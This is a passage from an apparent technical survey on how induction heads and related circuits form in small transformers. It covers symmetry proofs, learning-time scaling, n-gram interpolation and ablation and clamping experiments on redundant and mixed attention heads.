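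The architecture is a disentangled transformer with two attention layers of one head each and a linear output layer. It has no feed-forward layers, and each head has one merged query-key matrix. That makes $28D^2$ trainable weights, or 28,672 for $D = 32$. The theorem assumes that all of them start at zero, that every step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, and that rotating the item and label vectors, or the position vectors, leaves the distribution unchanged. Under these assumptions the weights always have a form with only 19 free numbers, whatever $D$ and $N$ are. The first layer, for example, is always

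$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha_1 I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha_2 I + \alpha_3 M \end{pmatrix}$$

where the upper left block compares contents and the lower right block compares positions. The second layer has 12 such numbers, $\beta_1$ to $\beta_{12}$, and the output layer has four, $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_4$.

The proof uses symmetry. Rotating every item and label by the same rotation $E$ leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient is unchanged too. The same rotation turns a content block $G$ of the gradient into $E G E^\top$. So $G = E G E^\top$ for every rotation, and only multiples of the identity satisfy that. In the position blocks, the rotation must commute with the swap $M$, which also allows a multiple of $M$. Blocks that compare contents with positions must be zero, because reversing the sign of all the positions would reverse the sign of those blocks. The weights start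 at zero, which has the required form, and each step preserves that form. Nichani and colleagues use the same idea to show that relabelling the alphabet leaves a single free direction for their matching matrix.

Muşat and colleagues checked the confinement by training with ordinary random batches of 512 sequences, for $D = 16$ and $N$ of 4, 8 and 16, and plotting the weight matrices at several points. The plots show the predicted blocks. Since the theorem is exact for the average gradient, the only open question was whether the noise of finite batches spoils the pattern. Measuring the share of the weights outside the 19 dimensions would have answered this more precisely than plots. The theorem shows that weights that start in this form stay in it, not that training pulls other weights into it, so it doesn't cover a random start, however small.

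Of the 19 numbers, three grew large: $\alpha_3$, which makes each label attend to its own item; $\beta_2$, which makes the query attend to the label that has copied a matching item; and $\gamma_3$, which outputs the label found. Together they form an induction circuit, and the loss fell as they rose. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero and trained again, the curves were nearly the same and the circuit formed slightly earlier. Training these three numbers is therefore enough to form the circuit. This leaves open whether the model could solve the task without it, which one could test by holding $\beta_2$ at zero and training the other 18.

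### Why the time grows with the square of the context

Muşat and colleagues prove how long the circuit takes to form when only $\alpha_3$, $\beta_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are trained (written below as $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$). They assume gradient flow, orthonormal input vectors, and a query that always refers to the last pair. They count a parameter as having emerged when it passes 1/2. First $\gamma$ emerges, after a time of order $N$, then $\beta$ and finally $\alpha$, both after times of order $N^2$.

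Before training, both layers attend evenly. The second head outputs the average of the whole context, which contains the right label with a weight of about $1/2N$, and $\gamma$ grows because even this average is better than nothing. The signal for $\beta$ is weaker because it passes through two untrained layers. The right label gets about $1/2N$ of the second head's attention, and its own item makes up only about $1/2N$ of what the first head has copied to it. Once $\gamma$ has settled near 1, and as long as attention is still nearly even, their equations reduce for large $N$ to

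$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

It follows that $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$. The first layer learns slowly until the second has made some progress, and then it catches up. In this approximation, $\beta$ passes 1/2 at about $0.96N^2$ and $\alpha$ at about $1.7N^2$.

However, the threshold of 1/2 is a poor sign that the circuit works. With 16 pairs, when $\alpha$ reaches 1/2, the second head has about 3.3 per cent of its attention on the right label, compared with 3.1 per cent if attention were even. Growth from there is very fast, and by the same equations the circuit actually forms at about $2.5N^2$, so the quadratic law still holds, with a larger constant.

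The timing experiment used the three-number model under the same assumptions, with a threshold of 0.1 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to separate their times more clearly. The measured times followed the predicted powers of $N$, which confirms the algebra. The full model, where any pair can be queried, could still have a different constant or even a different scaling law. When the queried pair is not the last, all later positions have also copied a little of the queried item, which makes the right label harder to identify.

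These times depend on whether the layers are trained in stages. If the first layer already attended perfectly, $\beta$ would grow at a rate of about $1/N$, and the circuit would form in a time of order $N$. This fits the theorem of Wang and colleagues, who freeze a finished first layer and find a plateau proportional to sequence length. A proof that assumes staged training can therefore be right about the final circuit but wrong about how training time grows with context length. It can also be wrong about the order of learning, because here the layers form from last to first.

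### What training could have produced instead

A match is informative only if the model could have learned something else. Both single-parent models had one real alternative, the second induction algorithm that Elhage and colleagues describe, in which the first head copies positions instead of preceding tokens. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, this algorithm needs only three of the 19 numbers: $\alpha_1$ to find the earlier copy of the query, $\beta_{10}$ to match the copied position with the label's, and $\gamma_3$ to output the label. The full model of Nichani and colleagues has the corresponding blocks, but they stayed small. Training arrived at the circuit with the previous-token head instead.

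The gradient at the start of training suggests why. In the item-label task, the untrained first head gives each position an average of the tokens up to that point. Because no position can look ahead, an item has the most weight in the averages at its own position and just after it, where its label is. Matching the query against copied items is therefore slightly useful from the beginning. But the query's own average weights all positions equally, so matching on copied positions is useless until the first layer has learned to look for copies.

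The model's design also ruled out other alternatives. It has one head per layer, so two heads cannot share a task or duplicate each other, and it stores each head's output in a separate slot, so the outputs cannot overlap. Shared or duplicated tasks and overlapping outputs are two of the main ways an ordinary transformer could depart from the construction, and training one-head disentangled models cannot show how often they occur.

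Nichani and colleagues prove that any attention-only transformer can be rewritten as a disentangled one with the same depth and number of heads. The two kinds of model can compute the same functions, but gradient descent can still train them differently. A merged query-key matrix that starts at zero can start to grow as soon as a gradient reaches it, while separate query and key matrices that both start at zero stay at zero. This is an extreme case of the delay in the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

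This also weakens one piece of evidence from the joint run of Chen and colleagues. The first layer's query and key matrices started at 0.001 times the identity and stayed close to that. The researchers take this as justification for leaving the matrices out of the theory, but matrices that small would have grown very slowly at first even if attending by content had been useful.

In two further runs, which come closer to ordinary training, Nichani and colleagues trained a standard transformer with one head per layer, feed-forward layers and fixed random embeddings. Its average first-layer attention roughly followed the graph of parents. With the random graph, though, tokens without a parent seemed to attend to the first token, whereas the construction spreads their attention evenly.

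Muşat and colleagues trained a standard attention-only transformer on the item-label task for 300 steps from random weights, with all layers training together. When its weights were expressed in terms of the token and position embeddings, each attention layer and the output again had one dominant block, with some noise. The residual stream had 2,048 dimensions, while the 32 tokens and 32 positions, with all the copies two heads can make of them, need at most 256. Random vectors in a space that large are almost at right angles to each other, so the model was nearly disentangled from the start and its single heads did not need to share directions.

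## Reading attention and weights in standard two-layer transformers

The standard transformer that Muşat and colleagues trained had at least eight times as many residual dimensions as its circuit could use, which left room for its heads to avoid overlapping. Small transformers are often much narrower, and several of the experiments below use between 32 and 128 dimensions. They also learn their own embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and positions, so researchers don't know in advance which directions hold the current token and which hold the preceding one. This means they can't look for a filled block in a weight matrix, as they could with disentangled models. Instead, they have tested how heads behave on chosen inputs, compared attention maps with a construction, or kept some directions fixed during training so that the weights stay readable.

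### Scores on repeated random tokens

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues studied how the attention heads of 34 transformers behave on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They defined an induction head by two behaviours. It attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and it makes the attended token a more likely output (copying).

Suppose the run is 50 tokens long. The token at position 60 also appears at position 10, so an induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11. A head that spread its attention evenly would put 1/60 of it there, or 1.7 per cent, and a perfect induction head would put all of it there. Real heads fall anywhere between, but Olsson and colleagues found a clear group far above chance. The tokens have to be random because in ordinary text a head could score well by attending to earlier words that would plausibly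 come next.

Both properties belong to the second head of the circuit. Neither requires a previous-token head in the first layer, and a head that used the position-copying algorithm described by Elhage and colleagues could score just as well. In small attention-only models, reading the weights can show which mechanism a head uses. Elhage and colleagues had already traced the two-head mechanism this way, and Olsson and colleagues added the effects of removing heads (more than 50,000 removals across all their models and training snapshots). Olsson and colleagues therefore rate their evidence on small attention-only models as strong and causal.

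"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence lower for models with feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to everything in the residual stream at once, so its output doesn't divide into one part per head, and multiplying matrices along a path no longer gives the path's effect. For small models of this kind, the paper still claims strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium evidence that they account for most of it. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

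These ratings also concern whether induction heads explain in-context learning, not whether the heads implement the circuits that the proofs construct. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. This gap opened abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the gap opened at a different point too. That is good evidence that induction heads and in-context learning are linked, but the results would look the same whichever induction algorithm the heads used.

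### Stored pairs in a shared residual stream

Olsson and colleagues describe induction as a rule that works for any tokens A and B. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) found that whether it does depends on the training data. Their sequences use a vocabulary of 65 characters and mostly follow the character-pair statistics of Shakespeare's text. The exceptions are a few trigger characters in each sequence. The same output character follows every occurrence of a given trigger within a sequence, but it is drawn afresh for each new sequence. The model can memorise the Shakespeare statistics, but it has to find the output characters in the context.

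They first trained a standard two-layer transformer with one head per layer and feed-forward layers. After a trigger's first occurrence, it predicted the output character correctly more than 99 per cent of the time if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 per cent of the time if they varied. A one-layer model was correct about 55 per cent of the time. In both two-layer models, the first head attended to the previous token. The second head matched any repeated character to its earlier copies when triggers varied, but when they were constant it did so only for characters that had served as triggers in training. The constant-trigger model has the two-head layout of the induction circuit, but it applies the rule only to a stored list of characters and would fail Olsson and colleagues' test on most random tokens.

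For this standard model, the comparison with the circuit is based on accuracy and attention maps. To read the weights, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model. They kept the shared residual stream but fixed the token, position and output vectors at random values. They also fixed both heads' value matrices and the first head's output matrix. This left four trainable matrices: one for each head's attention, one for the second head's output, and one for a linear feed-forward layer.

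With known directions, one can write down the weights that an induction circuit should have:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} e_k\, \tilde e_k^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_k u_k\, \hat e_k^\top$$

Here $p_t$ is the vector for position $t$ and $e_k$ is the vector for character $k$. The vector $\tilde e_k$ is the first head's output when it copies $k$, $\hat e_k$ is the output of the second head's value matrix for $k$, and $u_k$ is the direction that raises the probability of $k$. $Q$ is the set of possible triggers. Each matrix stores pairs. The first links each position to the one before it, the second links a character to its copied form, and the third links an attended character to the matching output.

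The vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, because 65 characters and 256 positions already make 321 vectors in 128 dimensions. But this way of storing pairs still works when the vectors overlap somewhat. A rough calculation for $W_K^1$, with all 255 pairs stored at equal strength, gives a score of about 1 for a correct pair and between about -0.18 and 0.18 for most wrong pairs.

The memory-recall probe takes each predicted pair, multiplies the trained matrix by the pair's first vector $u_i$, and checks whether the correct partner $v_j$ scores higher than every other candidate. The result is the share of pairs that pass:

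$$R(W) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{1}\left\{ \arg\max_{j'} v_{j'}^\top W u_i = j \right\}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of predicted pairs. For the feed-forward layer, Bietti and colleagues computed predictions from that layer alone and measured their average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, from the Shakespeare statistics.

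This probe is closer to a comparison of weights than an attention map is, but it tests only how the scores rank. Suppose the previous position scores 1 and all 255 others score 0. The probe counts this as a success, yet the softmax puts only 1.05 per cent of the attention on the previous position, against 0.39 per cent if attention were even. At a score of 10, the share is 98.9 per cent, and the probe gives the same result. A recall of 1 therefore means that the weights rank the previous position first, but one also needs the accuracy to know whether they are large enough to work. The probe also ignores anything a matrix may have learned besides the predicted pairs.

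### The order in which the pairs appear

To find the order in which the matrices learn, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on the output characters, and froze different matrices for the first 300 steps. While $W_O^2$ was frozen, the two attention matrices learned nothing. When they trained $W_O^2$ alone, it learned the right pairs even though attention was still almost uniform. This works because the correct output character always appears in the context, whereas no other character is more common than usual. Accuracy stayed poor because knowing which characters are present isn't enough to determine which one followed the trigger.

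The second layer's attention matrix was easier to learn with the first layer's frozen than the other way around. The order of learning was therefore the output matrix, then second-layer attention, then first-layer attention. Bietti and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized setting, three gradient steps in this order are enough. Muşat and colleagues later found the same order in their three-number model. Proofs that train the first layer to completion before the second use the reverse order.

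The previous-token head also formed unevenly, with its pairs for the first 64 positions appearing much sooner than those for later ones. The researchers suggest that early positions get most of the gradient because the second head needs to find only one earlier occurrence of a trigger, and the first occurrence usually comes early. In the constructions, the head attends to the previous token at every position. A trained model can reach high accuracy before its previous-token head does this, and nothing in this architecture forces it to learn the late positions afterward, because each position has its own vector.

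Training all four matrices on all the characters gave a less stable match. The model learned the Shakespeare statistics first and the induction circuit later. After that, the recall of $W_O^2$ and the fit of the feed-forward layer both got slightly worse. Bietti and colleagues think that the feed-forward layer had started to use the induction head's output, for instance to determine whether that output was reliable, so that their predicted weights no longer described the best solution. If so, a proof about the induction task alone can describe the circuit well when it forms but become less accurate as other parts of the model adapt to it.

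Bietti and colleagues also changed the distribution of output characters. Models trained with all output characters equally likely did well on other distributions too, while models trained with output characters that followed the Shakespeare statistics did worse on unusual ones. Most studies of this circuit don't test the input-output function beyond the training data, and this test shows that good accuracy in training doesn't guarantee a general copying rule. But the researchers did not remove or alter parts of the finished circuit, so their evidence covers the stored pairs and the order of learning, but not how the circuit responds to intervention.

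### Partial matches also count

Edelman and colleagues compared trained models with candidate strategies for the in-context Markov chain task, which partly showed exactly which estimate the models compute when each token has a single parent. In that case, a position either matches or doesn't. With two parents, a position can also match on one token and not on the other.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, found that trained heads use these partial matches. Their models have two heads in the first layer, which copy the tokens one and two places back, and one head in the second. The second head's score for an earlier position is the sum of a number $\beta_1$ if the more recent token of the history matches and $\beta_2$ if the older one does. If both numbers equal $\beta$, each matching token multiplies the position's weight by $w = e^\beta$, and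 the probability of token $m$ is

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\, x_s = m} w^{|M_s|}}{\sum_s w^{|M_s|}}$$

where $M_s$ is the set of history tokens that match at position $s$. The sums run over all positions that have a full history.

Take the ten tokens c a b b a b a c b a again. The current history is "b a". Two earlier positions match it fully, and b and c follow there. One position matches only on the recent token (b follows) and one only on the older token (a follows). The remaining four positions match on neither, and their tokens are two a's and two b's. The estimate depends on $w$ as follows:

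| Estimate | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1$, all positions equal | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| $w = 3$ | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| $w = 9$ | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| exact matches only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian, all tables equally likely | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Exact counting, the limit of very large $w$, assigns zero probability to a, which is too confident after only two observations. Moderate values of $w$ move some probability to a, as the Bayesian estimate does, but they also favour b over c because b is more common overall. When all tables are equally likely and independent, that preference is a mistake, because other histories carry no information about this one. The soft version therefore approximates the best estimate well but does not equal it.

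D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the best $\beta$ when all tables are equally likely. For their alphabet of five tokens and sequences of 64, it gives $w \approx 7.7$. If all histories are equally common, the second head then puts only about 43 per cent of its attention on exact matches, about 45 per cent on partial matches, and the rest on positions that match neither token. At 1,024 tokens, the same formula gives $w \approx 85$ and 91 per cent on exact matches. The counting circuit in the proofs is therefore the right description for long sequences, which the theorems also assume. At the lengths used in many laboratory experiments, it would be a poor estimator, and a well-trained head should not match it.

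### A token that stands for prior counts

A model can compute the Bayesian estimate exactly if every sequence begins with a beginning-of-sequence token. In the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, this token represents every token in the alphabet equally. If the second head gives it as much weight as $\alpha k$ exact matches, where $k$ is the size of the alphabet, this adds $\alpha$ to every count. In the ten-token example, with $\alpha = 1$, the beginning-of-sequence token gets 3/5 of the attention and each of the two exact matches gets 1/5. The output is 0.2 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.4 for c, as in the last row of the table.

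Sixty per cent of the attention then goes to a token with no information about the sequence. With an alphabet of five, a 64-token sequence typically contains two or three exact matches, so the share would be between 63 and 71 per cent. Someone who saw only the attention map could easily mistake this for an idle head, but the attention on the special token makes the estimate optimal.

Without the special token, the trained models spread their attention over partial matches. When the token was available, they attended to it and to exact matches. They came close to the Bayesian estimate in both cases, but the construction with very large weights and no special token did much worse on short sequences.

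The direct evidence on a standard transformer comes from a second task, in which histories that end in the same token have similar transition probabilities, so a partial match on the most recent token is informative. Adding the same constant to every count is no longer optimal. The standard model had 64 residual dimensions, learned embeddings, layer normalization and a feed-forward layer, and the researchers trained it with Adam for a million steps. Its first-layer heads copied the tokens one and two places back. Its second-layer head attended most to full matches but also to partial ones, even with the special token present. The trained disentangled model and the construction had very similar attention maps.

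On this task, a construction with only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ left to train performed as well as the fully trained models. This is good evidence that the performance requires little else, but weaker evidence that the trained models make the same predictions as the construction. D'Angelo and colleagues measure performance by the KL divergence from the true transition probabilities, which is the loss minus a constant. Two models can have the same divergence but make different predictions. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, for example, one model can predict 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.4 and 0.6. Measuring the distance between the trained models and the construction, as Edelman and colleagues did for their model and each candidate, would settle this.

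D'Angelo and colleagues compared weights only for the disentangled models. In these models, the second layer's matrix consists of nine blocks, one for each combination of a token copied at the current position and one copied at an earlier position. The construction uses two of these blocks, each a multiple of the identity. The same two blocks were prominent in the trained matrix, with $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$ on the second task. That order makes sense because the recent token is the one that similar histories share, though they offer this as an interpretation, not a proof.

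Part of this agreement was predictable. They prove that if a disentangled model starts at zero and follows the average gradient, relabelling symmetry keeps each block a multiple of the identity, apart from a constant that does not affect the softmax. In that setting, the shape inside the blocks would not be evidence for the circuit. Symmetry allows all nine blocks to be filled, so the informative result is that training filled the two useful ones.

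The disentangled model without the special token started with first-layer heads that already copied the right positions, so it provides evidence only about learning in the second layer. The maps for the other models don't have this problem, but many of them come from what the researchers call the converged seed, so they can't show how often training produces the circuit. The first layer also had no spare heads, as in the experiments of Nichani and colleagues.

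### A three-layer circuit that does not look for matches

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, made the same kind of comparison for a task on which an induction circuit would be of little use. The transition table is now the same in every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights. To generate a token, the process picks one of the last $m$ positions at random, with probabilities $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, and applies the table to the token there. These probabilities change from sequence to sequence, so the model has to estimate them from the context.

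Their construction has three attention layers with one head each. The first head works out which earlier position probably produced each token. Suppose that a follows b with probability 0.6 and follows c with probability 0.2, and that an a has b one place back and c two places back. If both places are equally likely beforehand, the first place is responsible with probability $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$. The head computes this directly as its attention, because its scores are the logarithms of the table's entries and the softmax does the division. The second layer averages these responsibilities over the sequence. The third layer attends to the last $m$ tokens with weights

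$$\tilde\lambda_g = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \bar\gamma_g)}{\sum_h \exp(\beta\, \bar\gamma_h)}$$

where $\bar\gamma_g$ is the average responsibility of the position $g$ places back, and the output layer applies the table to the result. This formula is one step of mirror descent, an optimization method suited to probabilities because it multiplies them by positive factors and rescales them to sum to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that it approximates the Bayesian estimate when the sequence contains little evidence. They do not prove that training finds it.

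Three-layer disentangled and standard transformers, trained on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens, performed like the construction at all lengths. On short sequences, they came close to the Bayesian optimum, where many different circuits would perform alike. On longer sequences, the one-step estimate falls short of the optimum, and the trained models fell short by about the same amount. This similar shortfall is better evidence of a shared method than the near-optimal results on short sequences. But the measure is again the distance from the truth, and some of the shortfall could come from a limit on what any three-layer model of this kind can do.

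The attention maps of both trained models closely matched the construction's. D'Angelo and Flammarion also checked the weights of one matrix, the first-layer attention matrix of the disentangled model, and found that after a softmax it closely resembled the true transition table. This agreement is closer than the circuit requires, because adding the same number to all the scores for a given current token would leave the attention unchanged but distort the recovered table. They did not make a similar comparison for the position tables of the second and third layers or for any matrix of the standard model, so the evidence for those is in the attention maps.

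They also identify a step that attention maps can't reveal. Their construction outputs probabilities directly, but a standard language model ends in a softmax, which exponentiates its inputs. To output a probability of 0.4, the model has to give the softmax the logarithm of 0.4 (up to a constant). D'Angelo and Flammarion avoided this step by training on squared error without a final softmax and without feed-forward layers. D'Angelo and colleagues trained their standard transformer in the usual way, so it presumably had to learn the step. Its feed-forward layer may take the logarithm and could also do some of the smoothing, and the attention maps could match the construction in either case.

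A trained five-layer disentangled model performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent. D'Angelo and Flammarion describe this as a comparison of performance only. On long sequences, results varied between training runs, and some runs did better than two steps would, so the deeper model may compute something other than those two steps.

The architectures differ in ways that limit what each comparison can establish:

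| Model | Attention layers and heads | Feed-forward layers | Fixed in advance | Closest comparison with the predicted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small attention-only | several sizes | none | nothing | weights, removal of heads |
| Bietti and colleagues, standard | 2 layers, 1 head each | yes | nothing | attention maps |
| Bietti and colleagues, simplified | 2 layers, 1 head each | one, linear | embeddings and some attention matrices | rank of predicted pairs, order of learning |
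| D'Angelo and colleagues, standard | 2 heads, then 1 | yes | vector of the special token | attention maps |
| D'Angelo and colleagues, disentangled | 2 heads, then 1 | none | vector of the special token | second-layer matching weights |
| D'Angelo and Flammarion, standard | 3 layers, 1 head each | none | nothing | attention maps |
| D'Angelo and Flammarion, disentangled | 3 layers, 1 head each | none | token vectors | first-layer attention matrix |

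## Redundant and mixed heads: ablation, clamping and decomposition

Most of the models described so far had no more first-layer heads than parents to copy, which left little room for two heads to do the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, gave a two-layer transformer eight heads per layer for a task that needs only one. They removed heads in various combinations, and also held parts of the circuit at ideal values throughout training to see how the rest developed.

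### Eight induction heads for one job

Each training sequence contains two pictures, each followed by a label, and then one of the pictures again, as in A 0 B 1 A. The model must output that picture's label, here 0. The pictures are handwritten characters, which a fixed image network turns into vectors. The main experiments use 50 characters and five labels. Labels are random in each sequence, so the model can't memorise which label belongs to which character. The task resembles Muşat and colleagues' item-label task, but with only two pairs. The model is an ordinary attention-only transformer with 64 residual dimensions, layer normalization and rotary position embeddings, trained from random initial weights.

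Accuracy first stayed near 50 per cent, because the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not how to tell which was right. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent. The model also did well on new characters and on pairs of labels that had never occurred together in training, so it had learned a general rule.

Singh and colleagues define a head's induction strength as its attention on the right label minus its attention on the wrong one. All eight second-layer heads ended up with some induction strength. Head 3 became strong first and stayed the strongest.

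Removing Head 3 from the fully trained model left accuracy at about 98 per cent, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. The other seven heads would seem to do nothing if judged by this test alone, so Singh and colleagues also switched off every second-layer head except one. Head 3 alone reached about 98 per cent, the same as the other seven together. Head 2 alone reached 75 per cent and Head 5 about 65 per cent, both well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two labels.

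Accuracy hides redundancy because it depends only on which label has the highest total score. Suppose Head 3 raises the right label's score by 4 relative to the wrong one, and the other seven heads together raise it by another 4. Counting only these two labels, the full model gives the right one a probability of 0.9997. Removing Head 3 lowers this to 0.982, so the answer is still right, but the loss is more than 50 times as high.

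The researchers also switched heads on one after another, from strongest to weakest, and the loss fell each time, with or without Head 3. They call the heads additive, which is partly a fact about the architecture, since a layer always sums its heads' outputs. The experiment also shows that the heads push the output in the same direction, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

### Previous-token heads that serve several induction heads

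Three first-layer heads (1, 2 and 5) attended to the previous token. To find out which induction heads used them, Singh and colleagues left one head active in each layer and checked whether accuracy rose above 50 per cent. Head 1 supported induction Head 3, Head 2 supported induction Heads 1, 2 and 3, and Head 5 supported induction Heads 1 and 3. The best pair, first-layer Head 2 with induction Head 3, reached 90 per cent. Removing the previous-token heads one at a time would have shown a strong effect only for Head 2. A standard score calculated from each pair's weights identified the main connections but was otherwise much noisier.

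The other five first-layer heads had a job that the circuit in the proofs doesn't include. In that circuit, the first layer determines only where the induction head attends, and the content it copies is the original token. To test this, Singh and colleagues removed first-layer heads but gave the second layer either its attention patterns or its value vectors (the content available for copying) from an intact run. Accuracy fell as follows:

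| First-layer heads removed | Second-layer attention restored | Second-layer values restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| the other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| all eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads mattered for where the second layer attends, as in the proofs, but the other five heads mattered a great deal for what it copies. Oddly, removing all eight heads did less damage than removing only those five when the second layer's attention was restored. A plausible reason is that the previous-token heads also add something to the copied content that the other five normally offset. In some single-head tests, accuracy improved when the researchers removed the previous-token heads and restored attention.

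### Holding parts of the circuit at ideal values

Removing heads from a trained model shows which heads it uses, but not what delayed the circuit's formation during training. To study the delay, Singh and colleagues used clamping, which holds a component's activity at a chosen value throughout training.

The researchers first tried a simpler approach, fixing a new model's first layer to the weights of a trained model. The second layer then learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights. The directions in which a first layer writes to the residual stream therefore depend on its starting weights, and a second layer with different starting weights has to learn to read them. Clamping activations avoids most of this problem. To clamp matching, for example, the researchers set the induction head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 elsewhere. To clamp copying,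 they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the output scores.

They applied the clamps to a model with only Head 3 active in the second layer:

| Held at ideal values | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| attention of one previous-token head | everything else | much the same |
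| whole first-layer computation | second-layer matching, copying | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | first layer, second-layer matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| matching, including the first layer's part | copying | smooth decline |
| first layer and copying | second-layer matching | nearly smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: the first layer's copying of the previous token, the second layer's matching, and the second layer's copying of the label. Earlier accounts mostly focused on the matching and treated copying as easy.

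They explain the plateau with a model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. If these are single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and the target is 1, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

and likewise for $b$ and $c$. If all three start at a small value $\varepsilon$, each grows at a rate of about $\varepsilon^2$, and leaving the plateau takes a time of order $1/\varepsilon$. With one of them fixed at 1, the time falls to order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With two fixed at 1, there is no plateau at all. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first two times are about 100 and 4.6.

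This fits the proofs quite well. The three numbers that form the circuit in Muşat and colleagues' model correspond to the same three parts. A product of two small numbers also causes the logarithmic factor in Wang and colleagues' plateau. The clamping experiments support the claim that staged training changes the timing, since an ideal first layer made the drop much shorter.

The clamps themselves affect learning, though. The first-layer clamp also keeps the copied tokens separate from the original ones, which makes the second layer's task easier. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably because some would otherwise have helped with the copied content.

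By clamping two of the three parts at a time, Singh and colleagues could also see how the data affects the remaining part. More characters slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. In the in-context Markov chain task, the same alphabet supplies both the tokens to match and the tokens to copy, so a larger alphabet would probably slow both. Most of these results, including the three-part explanation, held across five random starts.

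One clamp also revealed another circuit for the same task. When the researchers forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, the model still learned smoothly, by copying both labels from the sequence and subtracting the wrong one. They sometimes saw heads that attend to the wrong label in ordinary training when there were only two labels. They suspect that with more labels an imperfect version of this circuit is less reliable, so training doesn't reach it.

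A proof with one head per layer can represent the three-part product and the plateau, but not several heads contributing to one answer, a previous-token head that serves several induction heads, or separate first-layer heads that prepare the copied content. It also gives the wrong prediction for ablation, because removing the induction head from a one-head model destroys the circuit. The theorem could still describe the heads' combined output correctly, as with the head split into two half-strength copies.

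### Mixed attention with nothing lost

Heads can also depart from the construction by mixing jobs. Suppose that each token depends on the two before it, $x$ and $y$. Two clean heads would copy one of them each. Two mixed heads could instead attend to them with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and so copy

$$u = 0.7x + 0.3y, \qquad v = 0.3x + 0.7y$$

Neither result is one of the tokens, but a later linear map recovers both exactly:

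$$x = 1.75u - 0.75v, \qquad y = -0.75u + 1.75v$$

In the first equation, the coefficient of $x$ is $1.75 \times 0.7 - 0.75 \times 0.3 = 1$ and the coefficient of $y$ is $1.75 \times 0.3 - 0.75 \times 0.7 = 0$.

The second attention layer can include this map in its matching weights. With clean heads, it scores an earlier position by $x \cdot x' + y \cdot y'$, where the primes mark the tokens copied there. With mixed heads, it obtains exactly the same score from

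$$3.625\,(u \cdot u' + v \cdot v') - 2.625\,(u \cdot v' + v \cdot u')$$

The two networks have the same second-layer attention and the same output on every sequence. Only their weights and first-layer attention maps differ, and someone who compared those maps with the construction would report a mismatch.

Ablation would distinguish the networks, because removing the first clean head loses only $x$, while removing the first mixed head damages both $x$ and $y$. In the mixed case, the map then yields $-0.225x - 0.525y$ instead of $x$, and $0.525x + 1.225y$ instead of $y$.

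Undoing the mixing takes larger weights. If the heads attend with weights 0.55 and 0.45, the map needs entries of 5.5 and −4.5, and if they attend equally, no map can separate the tokens. A penalty on large weights would therefore favour clean heads, and starting from small weights probably does too.

The selector in Chen and colleagues' convergence proof compares each head only with itself and multiplies the results. It can't undo the mixing because that requires comparisons between heads, such as $u \cdot v'$, and negative weights. For example, let the current history be $x =$ b and $y =$ c. With the mixed heads, an earlier position with the same history scores $0.58 \times 0.58 = 0.34$, while one with b in both places scores $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. With clean heads, the scores would be 1 and 0. The matching history still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.13. To compensate,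 the model would have to either make the second layer's attention scale about eight times as large or widen the gap by sharpening its heads.

The clean heads in the theorem therefore result partly from the architecture, not only from the starting weights. This argument may not apply to the jointly trained model, whose second layer doesn't depend on the selector alone. The disentangled transformers of Nichani and colleagues are better evidence that training tends to produce clean heads. Their second layer can compare any head's output with any other's, so it could have undone mixing in the first layer, but the first-layer heads still learned one parent each.

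### More jobs than heads

The example above has as many heads as tokens to copy. Head superposition would also let a layer do more jobs than it has heads, though the jobs would interfere with each other somewhat.

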